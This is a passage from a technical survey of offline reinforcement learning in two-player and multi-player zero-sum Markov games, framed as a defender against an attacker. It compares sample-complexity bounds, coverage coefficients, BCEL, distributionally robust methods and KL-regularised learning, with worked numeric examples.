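The learner can compute this bound from the log without knowing C* or the equilibrium, but the bound holds only if the bonuses are large enough to cover the errors. It is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 in the worked example and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 in the pair of games, exactly what a1 loses in the second game. Good coverage of the equilibrium row lets the learner find a robust policy, and good coverage of the equilibrium column lets it show that no other policy is much better.

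### Letting one record inform another

Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration treats every joint action in every state separately, so it learns nothing about an attack from a thousand records of a nearly identical one. This makes it unworkable when there are too many combinations of state and joint action to cover individually. Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration, by Zhong and colleagues, describes each combination with d numbers, called features, and assumes that expected payoffs and next-state probabilities are linear functions of them. At each step, it has to estimate only d weights for the low values and d for the high values, and every record helps to determine them.

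The backward procedure is the same, but linear regression replaces the separate averages. Let φ be the feature vector of a situation. For each step, the learner computes the matrix

Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over all records,

where I is the identity matrix. The bonus is β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with β a multiplier of order dH. The square root is small if the log contains many records whose features point in similar directions to φ. If each joint action has a feature of its own, Λ just counts records, and the bonus becomes β/√(1 + n), much as before.

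Shared features can fill in a missing cell. Suppose that the learner assumes that each payoff is the sum of one number for the defender's action and one for the attacker's. With ten actions per player, it then estimates 20 numbers instead of 100 payoffs. In Cui and Du's example, the unseen payoff would have to be

(a2, b1) = (a1, b1) + (a2, b2) − (a1, b2) = 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.50.

With 10,000 records of each of the other three cells, the bonus for (a2, b1) is about 0.017β, compared with 0.010β for the recorded cells. Without shared features, it would remain at β no matter how many records of the other cells the log contained.

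But in both of Cui and Du's games the assumption is false, since the missing payoff is either 0 or 1. The learner would confidently play a2, and if the missing payoff is 0, it would get 0 against an attacker who plays b1. The bonus accounts for the amount of data but not for a wrong choice of features. Zhong and colleagues take the features as given and the linear relationship as exact. They note that this is a stronger assumption than linear values alone, but think it is probably needed for efficient computation.

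To state their guarantee, Zhong and colleagues define the relative uncertainty of a log. First add up √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over the steps of a game and take the expected total. Find the largest such total when the defender plays μ* and the attacker may play anything, and the largest when the attacker plays ν* and the defender may play anything. Relative uncertainty is the larger of the two, calculated for whichever equilibrium makes it smallest. They prove that, with high probability,

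duality gap ≤ 4β × relative uncertainty.

The proof bounds each player's loss separately, so here too the bound can be read for the defender alone. The defender's exploitability is at most 2β times the total for μ* against its worst-covered attacker.

Records outside the cross don't increase relative uncertainty, so the players who produced the log don't need to have played well. If both players in a three-by-three game choose at random, each joint action gets about a ninth of the records, and the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The learned policies can be much better than the random play in the log.

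Zhong and colleagues' lower bound, described in the previous section, also uses relative uncertainty. Its proof uses games in which the defender's first action determines the chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step rather than one that gives 0. Two games differ only in which of two actions has the slightly better chance. With 100 records of each action, the chances are about 49.4% and 50.6%, too close to tell apart reliably from the log. Any learner therefore often chooses badly in at least one of the games.

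The attacker has no influence in these games, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge when they reduce them to one-player problems. The lower bound therefore shows that scarce data about the defender's own options harms learning, but its proof involves no strategic opponent. The examples with unseen deviations provide the evidence that opponents create an additional need for coverage.

The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β, which grows with the number of features and the length of the game. Part of this factor arises because the learner uses the same records to estimate the values of later states and to predict which states come next, so the proof must allow for every value function the later steps might have produced. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reduces the bonus by a factor of √d.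 It splits the estimation error into a part that involves only the true values, which do not depend on the log, and a remainder that becomes negligible when the log is long enough. Its one-player analysis requires a log that covers every direction in feature space, which is a stronger condition than covering the situations one good policy can meet.

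## How many records are needed

Later work improved the bound for Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration by reducing the power of the horizon H and replacing the product AB with the sum A + B, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The coefficient C* also depends on the number of actions.

### The coefficient grows with the number of actions

Recall that C* is the largest ratio of d_departure(s, a, b) to d_log(s, a, b), where d_departure is the probability of a situation when only one player departs from equilibrium. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* notes that C* is at least as large as both A and B. The proof takes two lines:

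- If the attacker always plays b against μ*, every situation that arises includes b, so attack b must make up at least 1/C* of the log.
- This holds for each of the B attacks, and their shares add up to at most 1, so B/C* ≤ 1.

Swapping the two players' roles gives C* ≥ A. If the adversary has 1,000 possible attacks, the coefficient is therefore at least 1,000, however well the log is designed.

### The bounds side by side

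In the table, ε is the largest acceptable duality gap. For a log with full coverage, d_m is the probability of its rarest situation. VI-LCB-Game (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) is the discounted algorithm from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. C_clip is a variant of C* explained below. All entries omit constants and logarithms. If n records give a gap of order √(X/n), then reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of X/ε² records.

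| Method | Amount of data for a gap of ε | Minimum for the bound to apply | Best possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration | C* · S · A · B · H⁵ / ε² games | None | No |
| Refined version | C* · S · A · B · H³ / ε² games | C* · S · A · B · H⁴ games | In C*, S and H only |
| Strategy-wise bonus | C* · S · (A + B) · H⁴ / ε² games | None | Not in H |
| VI-LCB-Game | C_clip · S · (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) records | None | Yes |
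| Refined version, full coverage | H³ / (d_m ε²) games | H⁴ / d_m games | Yes |
| Refined version, players move in turn | C* · S · H³ / ε² games | C* · S · H⁴ games | Yes |

A logged game contains H records, so the units differ between rows.

Cui and Du obtained the refined version with two changes. One was to base the bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value, whereas the basic bonus allows for the largest possible spread, which can be as large as H. If a joint action always leads to states with values between 49 and 51 on a scale of 100, a few records are enough to estimate their average value well.

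The refined algorithm also splits the log differently. The basic algorithm uses only 1/H of the log for each step. The refined one computes rough values from a third of the log and uses another third, at every step, to estimate their averages. It splits only the last third by step, to estimate the small difference between the rough values and the final ones. This works only if the rough values are fairly accurate, so the bound holds only above a minimum log size. For a ten-step game with one state, ten actions per player and C* = 10, the minimum is ten million games.

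The full-coverage rate depends on the number of actions indirectly, through d_m. In a log that covers all S · A · B situations, at least one must have a probability of 1/(SAB) or less, so the bound is never below S · A · B · H³ / ε².

When players move in turn, A and B disappear because these games always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. But the state must include any move the second player has just seen, which makes S larger.

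### Why the product can become a sum

Cui and Du traced the factor AB to equilibria in which the players randomize over many actions, and left open whether it could be removed. A few months later, they removed it in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), where they explain the idea with a simple estimation problem.

Suppose we want a cautious estimate of the average of m unknown quantities and have n records, divided equally among them. One way is to estimate each quantity, subtract a margin for its error and average the results. Each quantity has n/m records, so the margin is about √(m/n). The other way is to average all the records and subtract a single margin of about 1/√n. With 100 quantities and 10,000 records, the margins are 0.1 and 0.01. The first method is too cautious because it allows for all 100 estimates being too high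 at once, when most of the errors cancel.

The payoff of a mixed policy pair is also an average, in which joint action (a, b) has weight μ(a)ν(b). In a one-step game with n(a, b) records of each joint action, the two margins are roughly

- item by item: the sum of μ(a)ν(b) / √n(a, b),
- directly: √( the sum of μ(a)²ν(b)² / n(a, b) ).

The direct margin is the main part of the strategy-wise bonus. If both players mix ten actions equally and each joint action has 100 records, the two margins are again 0.1 and 0.01. If neither player randomises, the two margins are equal.

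The learner gets only part of the reduction in records, because it compares infinitely many mixed policies and needs a margin that holds for all of them at once. That requirement multiplies the expression under the square root by up to about A + B, roughly the number of values that describe a policy pair. The number of records needed therefore falls by a factor of AB/(A + B), which is 5 when each player has ten actions.

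Prior knowledge can reduce this factor further. If the learner has a finite list of policy pairs that includes an equilibrium, the logarithm of the list's length replaces A + B, and C* is unchanged. For a million pairs the logarithm is about 14, whereas A + B is 1,010 if the defender has 10 actions and the attacker has 1,000.

The new bonus depends on the whole policy, so the learner can no longer subtract it from each cell and solve an ordinary payoff table. Instead, it searches for the defender policy with the highest guaranteed value. Cui and Du show that standard gradient methods can do this efficiently.

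VI-LCB-Game also replaces AB with A + B, but it keeps a separate penalty for every joint action and gets the saving from its proof. In the proof for Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, the defender's loss depends on the penalties incurred when μ* plays against an attacker policy that may mix all B attacks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* replaces that policy with the attacker's best reply to μ* in the low table. This reply needs only one attack per state, so at most S · A combinations of state and joint action can occur, instead of S · A · B.

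A situation of probability d adds about √(C* · d / n) to the loss, so the total over K situations is at most √(C* · K / n), reached when all K are equally likely. For one state and ten actions per player, reducing K from 100 to 10 lowers this maximum from 10√(C*/n) to 3.2√(C*/n). The attacker's half of the proof involves S · B situations, and the two halves together give S · (A + B).

When applied only to the defender, this argument requires about C₁ · S · A / ε² records in a one-step game, where C₁ is the largest coverage ratio when only the attacker deviates. The attacker's actions still affect the number of records needed, because the proof above also shows that C₁ is at least B.

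### Numbers, and what clipping changes

Take a one-step game with one state, ten actions per player, C* = 10 and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

- The AB form asks for 10 × 100 / 0.01 = 100,000 records.
- The A + B form asks for 10 × 20 / 0.01 = 20,000.

If the attacker has 1,000 actions instead, C* is at least 1,000. At that minimum, the A + B form requires 1,000 × 1,010 / 0.01, or about 100 million records. Having 100 times as many attacks therefore requires about 5,000 times as many records, because the number of attacks increases both C* and A + B.

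Clipping removes much of this double counting. C_clip is defined like C*, but with d_departure capped at 1/(S(A + B)). The cap is justified because each situation's payoff only has to be estimated to a certain accuracy, however often the situation comes up. A hundred records are enough to estimate a win rate to within about 0.05, whether the situation arises in every game or in one game in ten.

The next table compares the two coefficients for ten actions per player and ε = 0.1. The log is spread evenly over the joint actions that unilateral coverage requires, which makes C* as low as possible for each equilibrium.

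| Each player's equilibrium policy | Joint actions required | C* | Records, using C* | C_clip | Records, using C_clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1 action | 19 | 19 | 38,000 | 0.95 | 1,900 |
| Mixes 3 actions equally | 51 | 17 | 34,000 | 2.55 | 5,100 |
| Mixes all 10 equally | 100 | 10 | 20,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

With C*, the requirement falls as the equilibrium uses more actions, although the log has to cover more of the payoff table. With C_clip, it is simply 100 records for each required joint action. (VI-LCB-Game's theory treats payoffs as exact once seen, so for noisy payoffs one has to encode wins and losses as next states, which changes the totals by a constant factor.)

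Clipping matters more when the attacker has 1,000 attacks. Suppose the defender mixes its ten actions equally, the attacker uses no attack more than a tenth of the time, and the log is spread evenly over all 10,000 joint actions. Then C* is 1,000 but C_clip is only about 9.9, so the requirement drops from 100 million records to one million. The 100 million figure comes from multiplying the worst coverage ratio by the largest number of situations that could matter, and the two don't occur together in this game. If the equilibrium uses a single action for each player, a log confined to the 1,009 required joint actions needs only about 100,000 records.

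A log with badly distributed records can still need 100 million of them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* proves that for essentially every value of C_clip, there are a game and a log on which no algorithm can do substantially better than VI-LCB-Game. The proof uses a family of games that differ in a string of binary digits, with one digit for each action of the player with more actions. A log that is too short leaves many of the digits uncertain, so any algorithm makes large mistakes in some of the games.

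All these figures are worst-case orders of magnitude. They show how the requirement grows, but not whether a particular log is long enough, partly because C* depends on the unknown equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". A later section covers the paper's alternative, which measures coverage from a known reference policy and also gives a faster rate.

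Bounds adapted to the particular game would be more useful but are hard to get, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* explains. In one-player problems, such bounds rely on a unique best policy or a clear margin between the best policy and the rest. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, and when these are mixed, it isn't clear how to define such a margin.

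Learning from a log takes more records partly because the learner has to accept whatever the log contains. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm for a learner with a simulator that can produce a record of any joint action on request. It needs about S · (A + B) · H⁴ / ε² records, with no coverage coefficient. For 10 defender actions and 1,000 attacks, that is about 100,000 records, as few as with the best-placed log above. The algorithm achieves this by choosing its requests based on earlier results. Requesting every joint action equally often is simpler but takes about a million records.

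### More than two players

The number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts, so five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions but only 50 individual ones. If no player randomises at equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires 46 joint actions, made up of the equilibrium itself and, for each player, the nine in which only that player deviates.

Margins calculated item by item lead to a bound that grows with the product. With the strategy-wise bonus, Cui and Du get a bound that grows with the sum:

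C* · S² · H⁴ · (A₁ + … + A_m) / ε² games.

The full theorem has a further factor of m². The players' interests need not be opposed, so the algorithm can't rely on the structure of a zero-sum game. For each candidate combination of policies, it calculates a high estimate of what each player could earn by switching policies and a low estimate of what the player earns by staying. It adds up the differences and chooses the combination with the smallest total. The extra factor of S arises because the margins have to hold for the later values of every candidate. In the worst case, the algorithm has to check every candidate, which fits the difficulty of computing equilibria in such games even when all payoffs are known.

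The sum of the players' action counts replaces the product only when the log is already long. The theorem requires at least 8 · log(S · H · A₁ ⋯ A_m / δ) / p_min games, where p_min is the probability of the rarest situation that the log's distribution can produce. Suppose all five players mix their ten actions equally, so the log must cover all 100,000 joint actions. Even with uniform coverage, p_min is 1/100,000, and with δ = 0.01 the minimum is about 13 million games. The formula with the sum gives only 50,000 at ε = 0.1, before constants and the factor of m². If the equilibrium is pure, the log can concentrate on the 46 required joint actions. The minimum is then about 6,000 games, well below the 230,000 that the formula gives.

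## When less than unilateral coverage suffices

Unilateral coverage requires records of every departure from equilibrium, even those that are obviously bad for the player who makes them. But a few records may be enough to rule out such a departure, and its exact payoff then no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning (BCEL), a method for general function approximation, and prove that BCEL sometimes needs far fewer records than unilateral coverage suggests.

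The learner also needs less coverage if it can assume something about how payoffs vary between situations or what the attacker can do. A real attacker may violate such assumptions, so it matters how much the defender would then lose.

### Bounding the gain from every departure

BCEL starts with a list of candidate policy pairs and a class of value functions, each of which assigns an expected total payoff to every state and joint action. For each policy pair, it takes three steps:

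1. Check every value function against the log. The value of a recorded situation should match the payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. Discard the functions whose average squared mismatch is too large.
2. Among the remaining functions, find the highest and lowest values of the starting state. With high probability, the pair's true value lies between them.
3. For each player, find the departure with the highest upper value and subtract the lower value of the original pair. The larger of the two differences is the pair's estimated gap.

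BCEL returns the pair with the smallest estimated gap. Each player's values are calculated from that player's perspective, so the attacker's payoffs are the defender's with the sign reversed.

Next states are random, so even the true value function has some mismatch in step 1. The learner therefore subtracts the smallest mismatch any function in the class achieves when predicting the same targets.

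The gap here is the larger of the two players' possible gains from departing. The estimated gap is an optimistic value for departing minus a pessimistic value for staying, so it is at least as large as the true gap whenever the intervals are valid. The duality gap is the sum of the two players' gains, so it is at most twice the true gap.

Let U(π) and L(π) be the upper and lower values of a pair π, and let Δ(π) = U(π) − L(π) be its interval width. The shortfall of a departure is the amount by which its upper value falls below the highest upper value among the same player's departures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for every candidate pair π,

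gap of the result ≤ gap of π + max over players of min over departures π̃ of [ Δ(π̃) + Δ(π) + shortfall(π̃) ].

Another term, discussed below, allows for errors in the class of value functions. If π is an equilibrium pair, its gap is zero and only the last part remains.

The proof starts with the gap of BCEL's output, which is at most its estimated gap. That is at most the estimated gap of π, because BCEL minimizes the estimated gap. For each player, the estimated gap of π is the highest upper value of any departure minus L(π). The upper value of a departure π̃ is defined as L(π̃) + Δ(π̃) + shortfall(π̃). L(π̃) is at most the true value of π̃, and L(π) is at least the true value of π minus Δ(π), so substituting these gives the bound.

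If the log has n records and covers a pair with coefficient C, the interval width is of order √(C/n), apart from factors for the horizon and for the number of functions and policies. A guarantee based on unilateral coverage depends on the widest interval among all departures, whereas BCEL's guarantee depends on the departure with the smallest sum of width and shortfall.

For the defender alone, the proof for two-player zero-sum games gives a simpler bound. The defender's exploitability is at most the smallest sum of width and shortfall over the attacks against μ*, the equilibrium policy. Suppose there are two attacks:

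| Attack against μ* | Range for the defender's payoff | Width | Shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| b2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The bound is only 0.15 even though the log provides little information about b1. μ* earns at most 0.55 against b2, so the value of the game is at most 0.55. The learned policy secures at least 0.40, because μ* does and the learner picks the policy with the highest secured payoff.

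If the log instead has no records of b1, its range is 0 to 1. The shortfall of b2 then rises to 0.45 and the bound to 0.55, which guarantees nothing because the value of the game may be no higher than 0.55. BCEL therefore helps with attacks that the log covers thinly, but an attack missing from the log remains a problem unless other knowledge limits the damage it could do.

### An example with rarely recorded departures

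Zhang and colleagues use a three-by-three game to illustrate how less coverage can suffice. Each cell below shows a joint action's payoff and its probability in the log.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.50 (p1) | 0.75 (p2) | 0.75 (p2) |
| a2 | 0.25 (p2) | 0 (p3) | 0 (p3) |
| a3 | 0.25 (p2) | 0 (p3) | 0 (p3) |

In the paper's text, the column player maximises the payoff and (a1, b1) is the equilibrium, but these conflict because a maximising column player would switch from b1 to b2 and get 0.75. The example works if the row player is the defender, as elsewhere in this theory. The defender would then lose 0.25 by switching from a1, and the attacker would lose 0.25 by switching from b1.

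The log contains plenty of equilibrium play but few departures, so p2 is much smaller than p1. Unilateral coverage leads to a requirement of order 1/(p2 ε²) records for a gap of ε, because the log must pin down the payoffs of the rare departures to within ε. BCEL needs only on the order of max(1/p2, 1/(p1 ε²)). With p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.001, which makes p3 equal to 0.124, the figures are:

| Acceptable gap ε | Unilateral coverage: 1/(p2 ε²) | BCEL: max(1/p2, 1/(p1 ε²)) |
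|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 2 million |

To see where the saving comes from, suppose a log has 20,000 records, a joint action with n records has a simple margin of 1/√n, and the averages equal the true payoffs.

| Joint action | Records | Average | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
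| (a1, b2) and (a1, b3) | 20 each | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| (a2, b1) and (a3, b1) | 20 each | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.47 |

The margins on the departures are large, but even in the best case for the attacker, b2 and b3 do less damage than b1 against a1. Even in the best case for the defender, a2 and a3 earn less than a1 against b1. So the duality gap of (a1, b1) is at most 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. With only 2,000 records in the log, each departure would appear about twice, the margins would be 0.71, and the same calculation would give a useless bound of about 0.9.

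The formula leaves out a constant that depends on how bad the departures are. Here a departure lowers the payoff by 0.25, so about 1/0.25² = 16 records of each departure are enough to rule it out. If it lowered the payoff by only 0.01, about 10,000 records would be needed. The saving is large when departures are clearly bad but disappears when they are nearly as good as equilibrium play. In the worst case, BCEL's condition is the same as unilateral coverage.

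Much of the improvement comes from the analysis. In two-player zero-sum games, a slight variant of BCEL chooses each player's policy separately, using a pessimistic estimate of its value against the worst-case opponent. Cui and Du's algorithm with the strategy-wise bonus already did this for games with few states, and Zhang and colleagues show that their sharper guarantee also applies to that algorithm. When there are more than two players or the payoffs don't sum to zero, BCEL has to compare joint policies, and no efficient way to do this is known in general.

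### Assuming that values generalise

To learn about unrecorded situations from similar recorded ones, BCEL makes two assumptions about its class of value functions.

Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation to the true value function of every policy pair under consideration, including the departures. The approximation must be good in every situation those pairs can reach, not just the logged ones. Completeness means that if we take any function in the class and use it to compute the payoff plus the discounted average value of the next state, the result is also close to a function in the class.

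Jiang and Xie explain why realizability, which means that the function class contains the true values, may not be enough on its own. One popular method starts with any function in the class and repeatedly refits it to the payoff plus the discounted next value. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this method can diverge even with realizability and unlimited data.

A game with two states and no payoffs illustrates the problem. Both states lead to the second, and the function class assigns value w to the first and 2w to the second, with w the only learned parameter. The true values are zero, so w = 0 is correct. But if the log contains both states equally often, each refit multiplies w by 1.2γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, w grows from 1 to more than 30 in twenty rounds. Completeness fails because both states have the same target, 2γw, but every function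 in the class except zero gives them different values.

BCEL doesn't refit repeatedly, but it needs completeness to detect wrong functions. In this example, its mismatch measure captures less than a fifth of the true squared mismatch, so more wrong functions pass the check and the intervals widen. A failure of realizability is worse, because the learner may discard every accurate function and the interval may miss the true value. BCEL's bound allows for small failures through an extra term, 4√ε_F / (1 − γ), where ε_F is the squared error of the best approximation. With γ = 0.99 and a typical error of 0.01 per step, this term is 4 on a scale of 100.

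Enlarging the function class doesn't reliably help. Jiang and Xie point out that it can make the violation of completeness worse, because each added function creates a new target that the class must also contain.

When the assumptions hold, less coverage is needed. BCEL's coefficient compares a policy pair with the log only through the errors that functions in the class can make, and it is never larger than the ordinary coverage coefficient. For linear classes, Jiang and Xie show that BCEL's coefficient can be finite even if a policy visits situations missing from the log, much as shared features filled in a missing cell earlier.

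Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, show how much such structure can save with many players. Their "interaction rank", K, limits how many players' actions can appear together in one term of the payoff. With K = 2, a player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve the player's own action and at most one other player's. Let C be the largest coverage ratio for any single player's actions. When N players all change their policies, the squared error of a general payoff model can grow by a factor of order C^N. For a model of rank K, the factor is at most of order

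(2(N − 1))^(2(K − 1)) · C^K.

With eight players, C = 10 and K = 2, this is about 20,000 instead of 100 million. With one defender and one attacker, every payoff has rank at most 2, so assuming K = 2 does not reduce the number.

An attack whose payoff doesn't fit the assumed structure can do damage the learner doesn't anticipate. The additive model described earlier matched every recorded cell of Cui and Du's game but was wrong about the missing one. Testing the model on held-out records from the same log would not have revealed the error.

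*Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) calculates how misleading such tests can be. Suppose two players each independently choose action 1 with probability p, and a model leaves out a payoff of c that arises only when both choose it. This omission adds c²p² to the average squared error on the log. If player 1 switches to always choosing action 1, the omission adds c²p, which is 100 times as much when p is 0.01. If player 1 never chose action 1 in the log, the data cannot reveal the omission.

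Their method instead compares models on the situations that departures would produce, and it selects no model if the log's distribution excludes any of those situations. It requires the logging probabilities. In simulated three-player games, it selected no model in all 61,440 runs with a missing action and selected one in about 92% of the rest. The researchers also tested it on games that none of the candidate models could represent exactly, using ordinary held-out error whenever the method selected no model. Players had less to gain from departing in 49% of these games than when held-out error was always used, and more to gain in 26%.

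### Assuming a limited attacker

BCEL's guarantee covers only departures to policies on its list. Zhang and colleagues call the result an "in-class" gap and consider it reasonable if all players must use restricted sets of policies. A shorter list contains fewer departures, so the log doesn't need to cover as much.

Let ε_Π be the largest amount by which an unrestricted player could do better than the best departure on the list. Then

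true gap ≤ in-class gap + ε_Π.

For each candidate defender policy, the list only needs to include some attack that is nearly as damaging as the worst possible one. The set of all deterministic attacks always meets this condition, with ε_Π = 0, because some deterministic attack is always a best response to a fixed defender policy.

In Cui and Du's small game, the defender can lose its entire payoff if the list of attacks is too short. Suppose the list contains only b2, and the log has many records of both defender actions against it. The learner correctly finds that a2 earns more than the other action, 0.75 rather than 0.50, and reports an in-class gap of zero. A real attacker can play b1 instead and reduce the payoff to 0. The defender then loses 0.75, which is the full value of ε_Π.

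The learner can't estimate ε_Π from a log that contains no b1, so justifying a restriction on attacks requires outside knowledge, such as the rules of the game or a physical limit on what an attacker can do.

### Adversaries that change only the environment

Distributionally robust offline learning addresses adversaries that can only disturb how the environment responds to the defender's actions. A single player learns from a log of one environment, the nominal environment, and must do well in the worst of a set of similar environments. The set might represent deliberate interference or differences between a simulator and the real world.

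*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) defines the set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each state and action, the adversary may choose any distribution of next states whose divergence from the nominal one is at most σ.

Suppose an action leads to a good state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad state worth 0 with probability 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of the bad state to about 0.26, which lowers the action's value from 0.90 to 0.74. The learner can calculate the reduced value from records of the nominal environment, without seeing the adversary act.

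The log still has to cover the situations into which the adversary can push the defender. Let μ* now be the robust policy, the one with the best worst-case value over the set. Shi and Chi's coverage coefficient is

C_rob = max over states, actions, steps and allowed environments P of min( d_{μ*,P}(s, a), 1/S ) / d_log(s, a).

Here d_{μ*,P}(s, a) is the probability that μ* reaches the state-action pair (s, a) in environment P, and S is the number of states. The cap of 1/S is a form of clipping, as in C_clip. The coefficient is finite only if the log covers the robust policy under every allowed environment. This requirement is the counterpart of one-sided coverage.

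Even a log produced by the robust policy can have a large coefficient. In the example, the adversary makes the bad state about 2.6 times as likely as in the log. If reaching some later state takes three such bad outcomes in a row, that state becomes about 17 times as likely.

KL divergence is infinite when a distribution gives positive probability to something that the nominal one rules out. The adversary can therefore make rare outcomes common but can't create new ones. So if the log covers the robust policy in the nominal environment, C_rob is also finite, though it may be much larger than the nominal coefficient. Other distances can require more coverage. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) uses total variation, the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into another. A set based on this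 distance can include transitions to states that the nominal environment never reaches.

Shi and Chi's algorithm works backwards like pessimistic value iteration, but it uses the worst allowed distribution of next states before subtracting a penalty. It needs roughly

S · C_rob · H⁵ / ( P_min σ² ε² )

records, once the log exceeds a minimum size. H is the number of steps, and P_min is the smallest positive probability of any next state when the robust policy plays in the nominal environment. Rare outcomes matter because the adversary can magnify them, and with them any error in their estimated probabilities. The bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which is probably an artefact of the analysis. For small σ, Shi and Chi's lower bound is S · C_rob · H⁴ / ε², which doesn't depend on σ.

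An ordinary attacker can also be treated as a change in the environment. Suppose that each attack makes up at least a share q of the records for every state and defender action, and that the next state encodes the payoff. An attacker who always uses one of these attacks then stays within a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the logged mixture, which is about 2.3 for a share of 10% and 6.9 for 0.1%. The log doesn't have to identify the attacks. But a KL uncertainty set large enough to include these attackers also includes disturbances that no attacker could cause, so the learned policy may be far too cautious. An attack with consequences that never appear in the log lies outside every such set, however large σ is.

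For cases where both the opponent and the environment can change, *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines the coverage conditions into "robust unilateral coverage", which requires the log to cover an equilibrium and every one-player departure from it in all allowed environments. Its algorithm is pessimistic about both the estimated environment and the possible disturbances around it. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n logged games, including in some settings with large state spaces.

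*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) considers a learner that can play new games in this setting. The learner uses its current policy pair in most games, but in a fixed share one player switches to an estimated best response, because the current pair may never reach the situations that a departure would. If the share is 20%, for example, each player departs in 10% of the games. The new records thus concentrate on the departures that look most profitable, which also matter most in BCEL's bound.

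## Coverage measured from a known reference policy

Unilateral coverage depends on an equilibrium that the learner doesn't yet know, so the learner can't check the condition in advance. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) objects that this is circular. The problem is worse when the players' interests aren't directly opposed, because such games can have several equilibria and there is no known efficient general method for finding one.

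The earlier guarantees still hold despite this objection, because pessimistic algorithms can run without knowing C* and, in a zero-sum game, the high and low values they compute bound the exploitability afterwards.

### Replacing the equilibrium with a reference

Chen and Zhang instead measure coverage from a reference, which is a known policy for each player. The log must cover every situation that can arise when one player deviates from its reference policy in any way and the others follow theirs. C_ref is the largest coverage ratio over these deviations. The reference might be the policy that produced the log or an earlier, validated policy.

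Calculating C_ref doesn't involve an equilibrium. Suppose the log of a one-step game comes from two reference players who acted independently, and the reference attacker used one attack with probability 0.001. If the attacker always uses that attack while the defender keeps to its reference policy, the attack becomes 1,000 times as common as in the log. C_ref is therefore at least 1,000, and exactly 1,000 if neither player has a rarer action.

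A log that covers departures from the reference may still say little about an equilibrium far away from it. Chen and Zhang therefore also change the game, by penalising each player for leaving its reference. This is KL regularisation:

V_reg(μ, ν) = V(μ, ν) − KL(μ, μ_ref)/η + KL(ν, ν_ref)/η.

The last term has a plus sign because the attacker wants a low total. KL(ν, ν_ref) is the average of log(ν(b)/ν_ref(b)) over attacks b drawn from ν. A large η means a weak penalty. In a game with several steps, the penalty applies to the players at every step.

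Against a fixed opponent, the best policy in the regularised game is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η Q(a)) / Z,

where Q(a) is the player's expected payoff from action a and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, exp(η Q(a)) is at most e^η and Z is at least 1, so no action becomes more than e^η times as likely as under the reference.

Both players' policies in the regularised equilibrium have this form, so this limit implies that in a one-step game with two players, the log covers departures from that equilibrium with a coefficient of at most e^η · C_ref. With m players, the factor e^η becomes e^(η(m−1)), because each of the m − 1 opponents' policies may differ from its reference.

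### Caution without a bonus

The formula can also replace an explicit penalty for scarce data. Suppose one action has a reliable estimate of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 1 based on a single lucky record. If the reference policy uses the second action 0.1% of the time, a learner with η = 1 uses it only 0.16% of the time.

But the formula doesn't include the number of records. If the reference used the barely tested action half the time, the learner would use it 62% of the time. Regularisation therefore keeps the learner away from actions the log lacks only where the reference avoids them, and the coverage condition has to guarantee that it does. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a one-player, single-decision example in which learning from the raw estimates fails under single-policy coverage despite the penalty.

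### Why curvature gives a faster rate

The loss of a pessimistic learner is roughly proportional to its estimation errors, which shrink as 1/√n. In the regularised game, the loss is proportional to the squares of those errors. Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Pessimism*, start from the result that, against a fixed opponent, a policy π falls short of the regularised best response π† by exactly KL(π, π†)/η. If π is the best response to payoff estimates that are wrong by at most e, this shortfall is at most ηe²/2.

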